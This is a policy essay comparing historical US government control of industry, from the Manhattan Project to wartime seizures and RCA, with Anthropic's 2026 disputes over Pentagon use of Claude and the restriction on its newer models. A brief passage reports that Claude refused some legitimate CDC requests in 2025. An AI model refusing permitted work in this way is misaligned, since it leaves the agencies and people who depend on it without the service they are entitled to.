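Few Manhattan Project scientists objected to Army control while they and the Army both wanted a bomb before Germany had one. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos late in 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb, but apparently no other scientist resigned for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Army went on preparing to use the bomb against Japan.

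### What became of the protests

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes how the news reached the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where the physicist James Franck set up a committee to study the question. The committee's seven members, who included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, finished their report in ten days.

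*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued mainly from foreign policy. Scientists elsewhere already knew the physics, so the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years. Without international control, an arms race would begin as soon as the world learned that the bomb existed. A surprise attack would make other countries less willing to trust American promises, so the committee preferred to demonstrate the bomb first in an uninhabited place. The forecast of a short American monopoly proved correct when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

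The committee's members wrote in the preamble, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, and nine days later the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier decision. Manhattan Project officials censored some passages before the report became public in early 1946, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*.

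Szilard then tried to reach Truman directly. In the first version of his petition, dated 3 July (Szilard, 1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*), he told the president that the scientists' work had put atomic bombs "in the hands of the Army" and that the decision to use them was Truman's. He wrote that until recently the scientists had had to reckon with a possible atomic attack on the United States, and he asked Truman not to use the bomb in the present phase of the war. In a cover letter to colleagues at other sites, he wrote that people condemned ordinary Germans for keeping silent about Nazi crimes, and that the scientists would have less excuse for staying silent.

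Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest* reports that on the day Szilard wrote that letter, Groves asked Winston Churchill's science adviser how to combat Szilard and his colleagues. The FBI was already following Szilard. By 17 July he had 69 co-signers in Chicago and a milder text, which asked Truman to use the bomb only if Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and refused them. The petition moved slowly through Army channels while Truman was at Potsdam, and he apparently never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

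A faster messenger probably would not have changed the result. The project's scientists disagreed among themselves, and a scientific panel that included Oppenheimer had recommended using the bomb, according to Macmillan's *Petition to the President of the United States, July 17, 1945* (1945), so officials who wanted expert support for their decision could find it. The protesters had also lost most of their bargaining power by then. A strike in Chicago in 1943 might have delayed the bomb, but the Army successfully tested one the day before Szilard dated his final petition.

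### What the scientists won in 1946

After the war, the scientists had another chance to influence who controlled atomic energy. The War Department drafted the May-Johnson bill, which Congress received in October 1945. Garisto (2021) explains in *Introduction of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that the bill would have created a commission of military and civilian experts to control every form of atomic energy. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could have faced ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

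The scientists split again, roughly by seniority. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found the bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had tolerated military control during the war but wanted to share research freely again in peacetime. They lobbied Congress and wrote for the press. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some were convinced nationalizing atomic research would be a fatal error and talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

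Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill, and Truman withdrew his support. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that gave authority to civilians. According to a history from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, Groves opposed it as too weak on security. He also disliked civilians having custody of the bombs. Both chambers passed McMahon's bill in the summer of 1946, and Truman signed it on 1 August as the Atomic Energy Act. At the start of 1947, the Army handed its plants, laboratories and staff to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians.

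The scientists failed in 1945 but partly succeeded in 1946, mostly because the argument had become public by then. During the war they could only write to officials, through officers who disagreed with them. Once the public knew about the bomb, they could speak to voters, journalists and senators. People inside a secret AI project would be in the same position as the scientists in 1945, and they might not get a second chance if the system gave the government a decisive advantage before the public heard about it.

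The act also gave the scientists less than they wanted. It made atomic energy a government monopoly, and the commission owned nearly all fissile material and the factories that produced it. Information about weapons was automatically secret, no matter who discovered it. The armed forces got a liaison committee, and the president could transfer bombs to military custody, as presidents did during the 1950s. Control had passed from generals to civilian officials, and the scientists who had invented the bomb could advise those officials but not overrule them.

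Oppenheimer's later career shows how little influence that advice could have. In October 1949 the commission's main advisory committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead in January 1950. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953 and voted four to one in June 1954 not to restore it. The charges concerned, among other things, his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, his past Communist associations and his honesty with investigators, although the majority said they had based their decision on his character and associations. The US energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022.

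The civilian Atomic Energy Commission, not the Army, withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance. Many of his colleagues had campaigned to create the commission. This should discourage developers who hope that civilian rather than military control would preserve their influence, because officials of either kind can end it by withdrawing a clearance.

### The case that civilian control of the bomb worked

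Many people see the same history as a success. Atomic Archive describes the outcome of 1946 as a victory for supporters of civilian authority. On this view, the scientists were never supposed to decide. Truman, an elected president, was accountable for the bombing of Japan, and after Nagasaki he ordered that nobody use another bomb without his express authority. He did not use one in Korea, and no state has used one in war since 1945. Aschenbrenner relies on this record when he compares a private superintelligence with a private nuclear arsenal.

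The protesters' words support part of this argument. Szilard addressed the president as commander-in-chief and asked him to decide differently, but did not claim that the decision belonged to scientists. There also seems little reason to have preferred a veto for Oppenheimer, since he would have approved the attack in 1945. The defenders of civilian authority have the stronger case about who had the better right to decide.

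The record is weaker evidence that a government would use superintelligence with restraint, because for most of the nuclear age another country could have retaliated. The United States had the bomb alone for only four years, with few weapons at first, and it did not try to rule the world. That is mildly encouraging, but it is a single example, and a decisive advantage in AI might last much longer.

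### Seizures that left the managers in charge

The wartime factory seizures are a better guide to military oversight, the milder form of takeover. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) counts more than four dozen occasions when the government seized companies during labour disputes in the Second World War. The government acted mainly under two wartime laws. The later one, the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, let the president take immediate possession of plants making goods needed for the war. Congress let it expire after the war.

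According to *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes* (Willcox and Landis, 1948), the president usually signed an order directing an official, generally the secretary of war or the navy, to take possession of the plant and run it in any way he thought necessary for winning the war. A later paragraph of the order directed him to let the managers carry on "to the maximum degree possible". A few officers then arrived, raised a flag and put up placards. Often the company's own president became the government's manager, and strikers went back to work because they were now, at least formally, working for their country.

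Willcox and Landis call the government's control in most of these cases nominal. They take their standard wording from the order for Cleveland Graphite Bronze, an Ohio maker of engine bearings where a strike had crippled war production. The Army held the company's plants for about nine weeks in the autumn of 1944, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*.

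John Ohly, who dealt with these disputes at the War Department, wrote a long account of them that the Army published as *Industrialists in Olive Drab* (Ohly, 1999). An earlier official history, *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), draws on his manuscript to describe the Army's procedures. In most seizures the company ran the plant as the Army's agent. This arrangement did not clearly divide decisions between officers and managers, so the Army worked out rules as it went along.

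Workers' complaints were the most common difficulty. If the company's agreement with the union required arbitration, Army officers stayed out. If arbitration was optional and talks had failed, they directed the company to accept it. If the agreement didn't provide for arbitration, the Army took part in the last stage of the complaint process and normally followed the advice of an impartial outsider. In the tense first days of some seizures, managers needed the Army's approval for serious punishments, because a few were eager to retaliate against strikers while soldiers were in the building.

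The Army also planned its exit carefully. A labour officer was supposed to settle outstanding complaints, help the company and the union reach a contract, and recommend a time for the handover. He would choose the end of a shift if the government was funding operations, but the Army could leave mid-shift if the company was funding them.

The seizures could be this mild because the government and the owners agreed on what to produce. The Army wanted bearings, and the company wanted to make them. An AI lab whose managers were willing to build what the Pentagon wanted could probably expect similar treatment.

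### What happened when managers refused

Air Associates, a small aircraft parts company in New Jersey, defied the government's labour mediators in 1941, and deliveries fell behind. The Army took over the plant on 31 October and soon restored production. It also pressed the board to replace the managers, and the board reluctantly agreed. The company signed a contract with the union on 26 December and got its plant back three days later. Within three months production had fallen behind again, and it improved only when the old managers returned in April 1942.

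S. A. Woods, which made artillery shells in Boston, was a harder case in August 1942. Its president and vice president owned a controlling interest, so no board could remove them. They refused to obey the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes, or to help run the plant for the government. The Army brought in another private company, the Murray Company of Texas, which operated the plant for the rest of the war.

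The Army kept control of Woods after it could get shells elsewhere for less. Its ordnance officers wanted to end the contract, but other officials feared that closing the shell plant would also shut the company's machinery plant and damage the government's labour policy. The owners got their property back at the end of August 1945, three years after losing it. Officials had found a new reason to stay when the original one disappeared, and the same could easily happen at an AI lab that the government took over to meet an emergency.

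The best-known refusal was by Sewell Avery, the head of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order company with 600 stores, 78,000 employees and 30 million customers. In 1944 he refused to obey the labour board's order to extend a union contract. His lawyers argued that the company's business had little to do with the war. But the company had earlier told the government that it was essential to the war effort, and had received tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce supplies. The attorney general, Francis Biddle, used those ratings to justify seizing the company. AI companies give officials the same argument when they cite national security to ask for chips, power or protection from Chinese rivals.

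Soldiers carried Avery out of his Chicago office on 27 April 1944, and newspapers across the country printed a photograph of it. The Commerce Department nominally ran the company for less than two weeks, while Avery managed most of its affairs by telephone. A Gallup poll found that about 60 per cent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake. The government returned the company on 9 May, after the workers voted to keep their union.

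Avery still refused to give way, and on 28 December the Army seized the company's properties in several cities. The War Department had protested that soldiers should not be running a civilian shop, but this time officers took the company's records and dismissed store managers who would not cooperate. TIME's *The Army's Here Again* reported that Avery still came to his office every day as "an executive with no work to do", while General Joseph Byron ran the business.

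A district court ruled the second seizure illegal, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in June 1945. The government returned everything it had seized at 11:59 p.m. on 18 October, and the Supreme Court then dismissed the case without deciding whether the seizure was legal. Avery recovered his company, but by then most of the union's demands were in force and the government had got the policy it wanted.

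### Taking a factory without fixing it

In the spring of 1942 the Navy seized Brewster Aeronautical, which made dive-bombers, because it was producing too little. The four companies the government had seized earlier had all been in labour disputes, according to TIME. *Under Private Operation* (Wanganui Chronicle, 1942) reported that after about a month Roosevelt ordered the Navy to return the plants, on the ground that private owners would now run them in a way consistent with the war effort.

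Roosevelt's confidence was misplaced. Brewster went through one president after another until the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser took the job himself in 1943. TIME's *Flicker of Hope* quoted a newspaper report from that year that the company had not delivered one aircraft under a $15 million Navy contract since a strike ended in August. The Navy could occupy Brewster in a day, but neither it nor the new managers could quickly fix a badly run company. A frontier lab depends even more than Brewster did on skills that its owners cannot produce by giving orders.

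The government had much more power over a contractor when it owned the factory. The Hudson Motor Car Company ran a $60 million Navy-owned arsenal in Detroit. An officer from Washington handed out notices saying that the Navy would change the management when Hudson's contract expired. One senior man heard about it from a janitor, according to TIME's *Commando Raid*. Hudson could not get the arsenal back, because it had never owned it. A founder who stayed on to manage his lab after a full takeover would be in much the same position.

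### Pressure on the workers

Government control could restrict employees even when it changed little for owners. Workers in a seized plant lost the right to strike, although they could still resign. Officials also used the military draft against strikers outside the seized plants. In June 1941 the head of the draft system told local boards to cancel the deferments of men who went on strike in defence industries. In 1943, when strikes closed coal mines, the War Department made detailed plans to draft the miners and order them back to work.

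In December 1944 the government told draft boards to call up men under 38 who left essential jobs without permission. The Army drafted more than 12,000 people this way and sent none of them back to war industry, partly because its officers did not expect good work from men drafted for refusing to work. One journalist estimated that 400,000 people took the most urgent jobs in January and February 1945, but that 300,000 others left such jobs to look for peacetime work.

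The War Department wanted a law that would let it assign civilians to jobs, but Congress never passed one. So even during a world war, with a draft in place, the American government had only crude ways to keep skilled people at work. It has not drafted anyone since 1973.

### How the Navy shaped RCA

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the Navy seized the private high-power radio stations that could reach across the oceans. *Engineering Bureau WWI*, the Navy's own account, lists stations belonging to Federal Telegraph and to American Marconi, the subsidiary of a British company, as well as a German-owned station on Long Island. The Navy also took the smaller stations it needed and closed the others, and some weeks later it ordered their equipment removed, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation.

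This was a full takeover, in which naval officers ran the stations and decided what they were for. Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, wanted to keep radio under government control after the war, but Congress refused. The Navy then looked for another way to keep radio in American hands. British Marconi was trying to buy the Alexanderson alternator, a powerful transmitter made by General Electric, and officers feared the sale would give a British company control of long-distance radio.

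On 7 April 1919 Rear Admiral William Bullard and other officers met General Electric's leaders in New York and asked them not to sell. A participant wrote in the magazine *Radio Broadcast* that Bullard stressed how serious the matter was for the nation. The Navy then encouraged General Electric to buy American Marconi from its British parent. The College of New Jersey's *RCA* describes the resulting Radio Corporation of America as an American monopoly of radio technology. General Electric was the main shareholder when RCA was incorporated on 17 October 1919, according to the Naval Submarine League.

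When the government gave up the wartime stations in 1920, American Marconi's went to RCA. Many of the same people stayed, including David Sarnoff, the future head of RCA, so in a practical sense control did come back. But the British parent had lost its American business to a new owner that suited the Navy. The Navy had no need to seize RCA because its founders had designed it to serve the Navy's purpose, with limits on foreign ownership and a government representative at board meetings.

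RCA is the closest of these cases to the merger that Aschenbrenner expects for the AI labs. General Electric agreed willingly because it gained a monopoly, and the deal required no general statute on radio ownership. A government seeking control of AI could offer a cooperative company the same bargain, and the founders of the other labs might then lose their companies to a competitor rather than to the state.

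### The Army's railroads

A government seizure can change little for a company's owners. In May 1948, when the railroads and their unions could not agree on a contract, President Truman ordered the Army to take over the lines. He used a 1916 wartime law, which still applied because the United States had not yet signed peace treaties. The companies kept running the trains and paying dividends, while a court barred the workers from striking, reasoning that the government was now their employer.

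The unions were furious and demanded that if the government called itself the operator of the railroads, it should take control of the companies' revenues as well as their employees. Willcox and Landis thought the unions had a point. They recommended that in future the government replace a seized company's chief executive with an outsider and take real control, so that workers would not see the arrangement as a sham. Following this advice with an AI lab would turn a seizure on paper into something much closer to a full takeover.

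Truman had the Army take over the railroads again in August 1950, during the Korean War. The Army kept formal possession until May 1952, while railroad managers again handled the daily work. Railroad owners lived with this arrangement for 21 months, but steel owners objected to a similar one and beat Truman in the Supreme Court in June 1952.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

None of these companies was much like a frontier lab. The government paid about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, so the project had no investors to dispossess and no share price to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic grew on private capital and need more of it every year. A government that took over either company would also have to pay its bills, because investors would be unlikely to keep funding a company they no longer controlled.

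The bomb had no customers either. Montgomery Ward's 30 million customers were American farmers and households, and the goods they bought were the same whoever ran the warehouse. The leading AI models have users all over the world, and foreign governments and businesses might stop using a model once the American military controlled it. The nearest precedent is radio, where the Navy treated foreign ownership as a problem and pushed the foreign owner out.

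AI also has several labs at the frontier, whereas the Manhattan Project had no American rival. When the Army seized a shell factory, it could eventually buy shells from another supplier. If the government seized only the leading AI lab, that lab's researchers and customers could move to a rival.

People already use these models at work and at home, so a seizure could be unpopular, as it was with Montgomery Ward. The dispute is also likely to be about the product itself, such as which orders a model should refuse. At the wartime plants, officials fought with owners over wages, unions and late deliveries, and hardly ever wanted a different product. The Army could therefore leave a factory's managers in place, whatever their views, as long as the bearings arrived. Managers who disagreed with the government about the product could not simply keep running the project, so a seizure would probably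 resemble S. A. Woods more than Cleveland Graphite Bronze.

The wartime seizures also had a natural end. The government gave some plants back during the war, often once managers and workers had settled their dispute, and gave up nearly all the rest after Japan surrendered. If officials took over an AI lab because of a long rivalry with China, it would be unclear what comparable event would end their control.

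## Whether an AI company can refuse its government

The US government clashed with Anthropic twice in 2026, both times over the product itself, unlike in most of the wartime seizures. In a dispute that began early in the year and is still in the courts, the Department of War demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. In June, the Commerce Department restricted who could use two newer Anthropic models, and that dispute ended in about 18 days.

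### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and were apparently pleased with it. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The department used a version called Claude Gov, under a usage policy less restrictive than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the company also permitted weapons development. But the policy never allowed mass surveillance of Americans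 or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not change or switch off a model after delivering it.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's platforms. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds, because he thought Claude was not reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. His objection to mass surveillance went beyond reliability, because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance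 that existing law was not written to address. Better models might eventually resolve his concern about weapons, but they would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged polite emails and draft contract terms. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. But on 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so Michael could presumably concede little.

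The department also began to worry about a comment an Anthropic executive had made to another software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael took the comment as a sign that the company might interfere with operations. Before the government took any action against the company, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's role in the operation.

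### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which nobody at the department had suggested before. He might instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, although it is doubtful that the act allows this. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the second that the department needed it.

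Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. Agencies that already relied on it, like the Department of War, had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that makes aircraft parts for the military from using Claude for its payroll.

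Agencies began to comply the same day. The personnel office blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff soon passed on instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred business customers wrote to the company in alarm. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood.

On 2 March Michael wrote the memo that justified the ban on Anthropic, in which he described the company as hostile. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the department's chief information officer then ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days. Yet on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

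### What rivals accepted and what their employees said

On the day the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department with AI. In a staff memo that soon leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He had just lost a customer to a rival, so his judgment is hardly neutral. But Hegseth's January instruction applied to every supplier, so any lab that sells AI to the department is supposed to accept the clause Anthropic refused, whatever technical safeguards its deal includes.

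Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company thought wrong, but it probably did little to limit what the military could do with AI. A rival stepped in within hours, much as supporters of frontier labs would have predicted.

On 13 March, employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, 38 people from major AI companies told Lin's court that the ban would discourage experts from debating how AI could be catastrophically misused.

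These protests did not force any employer to change its terms. Still, the employees were in a much better position than Leo Szilard when he petitioned President Truman in 1945. They could argue in open court because they worked for private companies. In a military project with security clearances, they would have had to be far more careful about what they said.

### The Pentagon's argument against a supplier's veto

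The Pentagon has a better argument than its officials' insults suggest. It holds that whoever controls the military should answer to voters, who elect the president but not a software company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, makes the argument most carefully. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it cannot reasonably become embedded in military systems while reserving "a private veto over lawful operations".

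The clause that the department wanted would not have legalized anything. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was sincere, the department was less concerned with doing either of these things than with defending the principle that Congress and the courts limit what the armed forces may do, and suppliers should not add limits of their own. Otherwise, a commander who relied on five companies' systems might have to remember five sets of rules.

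The two limits also raised a practical worry, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some requests, so a future version might refuse at a bad moment. The government cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency. The agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

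Anthropic replied that it had never asked for a say in operations. Amodei said the exceptions it wanted "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He argued that the company knew how its models fail, and a manufacturer who calls a product unsafe for some purpose is not claiming to command the customer. The limits had also been in place for two years with no recorded trouble for the military. Requiring only that uses be "lawful" is a weaker safeguard if, as Amodei believes, surveillance law has not caught up with AI. In secret programmes, the government's own lawyers often decide what the law allows long before a judge considers the question.

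The Pentagon is right in principle that an elected government should not need a supplier's permission to do what the law allows, and Amodei conceded most of this. That is a reason for the department to buy from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help it do. But it does not explain why the housing regulator should stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor should drop it from work unrelated to defence.

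### Why two courts disagreed

Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin, in California, heard the challenges to the announcements of 27 February and to Hegseth's use of the older law, which Congress passed after becoming worried in 2010 about attacks on military systems through global supply chains. She suspended all of these measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

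The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. The government based its whole case that Anthropic posed such a risk on Michael's four-page memo, which he wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that this was impossible, and the government dropped the point. The government then argued that a new version of Claude might contain hidden flaws, but admitted that this was true of any company's model. Its remaining argument was that the department did not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised the department in the press.

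Lin concluded in the order that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Lin also concluded that the government violated the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond before acting, and that no law allowed Hegseth to order other companies to boycott a supplier.

Anthropic lost one argument in California that matters for a takeover. It claimed, based on the steel seizure case, that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that it had not shown this, and she left the department free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier. A president therefore has wide freedom over what the government buys, though the courts may stop him from using it to punish a critic.

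The case in Washington, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went differently from the start. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered it. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during the conflict with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

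On 25 September the same judges ruled two to one against Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something hostile, since the words around it do. The majority held that a supplier manipulates a product whenever it deliberately controls how the product works, which includes training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but considered only its actions relevant under the act.

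*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority found sufficient risk because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. It ruled this way even though the evidence was that Anthropic cannot alter Claude once the military has it. In Washington, too, the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. By the majority's reasoning, any lab can count as a risk, even without control over a delivered model, because every lab decides how its next model will behave.

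Katsas also rejected the free speech claim. In his view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential, and would not have excluded it for its opinions about AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her objection that a contractor will now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a threat to national security. She thought Congress had passed the act to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

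Henderson's reading of what Congress was worried about is better, but Katsas's position is probably easier to defend from the text alone. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed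 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, each side has one victory. Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic's business with private companies and with the government outside the Pentagon. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

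### Who won the argument over Claude

This dispute was about the choice of goals, one of the four things that a developer can lose. The Pentagon wanted to decide what Claude could be used for. Anthropic kept both of its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer.

Neither ownership of the company nor custody of Claude was in dispute. But the military was already running copies of Claude that Anthropic could neither watch nor switch off. The company had given up exclusive control of those copies when it delivered them under a paid agreement. After that, only the contract and Claude's own refusals could keep the department from the two forbidden uses. Release became an issue only through Hegseth's boycott, which Lin struck down and which would have barred thousands of private companies from using a product already on the market.

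### The agencies that wanted Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were asking for Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use Mythos to defend computer systems. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access, helping national security customers secure important software for free. News reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began to deploy Mythos at about that time, and the White House budget office was drawing up rules for other agencies to use it. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos.

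The NSA is part of the Department of War, so if the reports are accurate, part of the department was using an Anthropic model weeks after the department's head had called the company a national security risk. Lin counted the discussions about Mythos as evidence that nobody in the government really believed Anthropic would poison its software.

A more charitable explanation is that an intelligence agency can reasonably decide a model is too unpredictable to support weapons but well worth using to look for weak points in a network, where people check the results. Even so, the reports suggest that officials would use a model despite considerable distrust if it was better than the alternatives.

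### Eighteen days without Fable

The June dispute was about the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models. It used export controls, which did not require the company's consent, unlike the early access Trump had ordered ten days earlier.

The directive was about foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

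The Cairo Review cites reports that the restriction followed a warning from Amazon Web Services about Fable's safeguards. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and is a large investor in the company, but that does not make the warning improper, because a cloud provider that notices a problem should report it. The reports do not establish what the government would have done without the warning.

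Anthropic obeyed the directive, but complained that officials had given no details of a problem that it considered minor.

The government never had to defend the restriction as fully as the Pentagon defended its ban, but it has a reasonable defence. If officials think a model may be dangerous, it makes sense to act first and investigate afterwards, since an attacker may need only a few days and the company loses only money. Officials may also have good reasons to keep the details secret. The nationality rule is harder to defend on these grounds. An American criminal could exploit a flaw as easily as a foreign criminal could, so a directive that left Americans' access untouched would have been an odd way to deal with it. Officials may have restricted access by nationality because export law was the power they had.

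Access returned after about 18 days, around the end of June. That is short for a government investigation, but if a lab has about four months to earn back its costs on a frontier model before rivals catch up, the suspension uses up 15 per cent of that time.

The government won this dispute on the first evening, because Anthropic complied within hours. The company later resumed its release, but on the government's schedule. Anthropic kept ownership, custody of the weights and the choice of goals throughout, apart from the limits on its foreign employees.

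A lawsuit would probably not have helped much against the June restriction. Anthropic got its first court order against the Pentagon 17 days after it sued, which was probably quick for such a case. An order that took as long in June would have come when the restriction was nearly over, and export decisions are harder to challenge in court than most other government decisions.

### Contract dispute, product recall or rehearsal

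These episodes may have been an ordinary contract dispute and a regulatory check rather than practice for a takeover, as some people see them. On this reading, the Pentagon and its supplier disagreed over a contract term, so they parted and the Pentagon bought elsewhere, which is nearly how Katsas and Rao described the dispute. The suspension of Fable looked like a product recall. Regulators often take a car or a medicine off the market while they check it, without anyone calling it nationalization.

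The facts support much of this. The government did not send soldiers into Anthropic's offices, take its computers, appoint a manager or demand shares. It ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, which officials would be unlikely to do first if they planned to seize the lab for that technology.

But an ordinary customer cannot forbid its other suppliers to trade with a company that turned it down, or threaten to prosecute that company unless it keeps helping for six more months. Lin drew the same distinction when she ruled that the government had acted as a sovereign, not as a buyer. The recall comparison also has a weakness, because a regulator who recalls a car normally says what is wrong with it, and the recall applies regardless of the driver's nationality.

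The episodes bear on a takeover mainly by showing which powers officials use first. Officials excluded Anthropic from contracts and restricted its exports. Both powers can hurt a company within hours, but neither gives the government a working system or makes engineers build one. The DPA was the only tool anyone mentioned that might have forced Anthropic to supply a version of Claude without its limits, and Hegseth never used it. It therefore remains untested whether an American lab can refuse a direct order to change its model.

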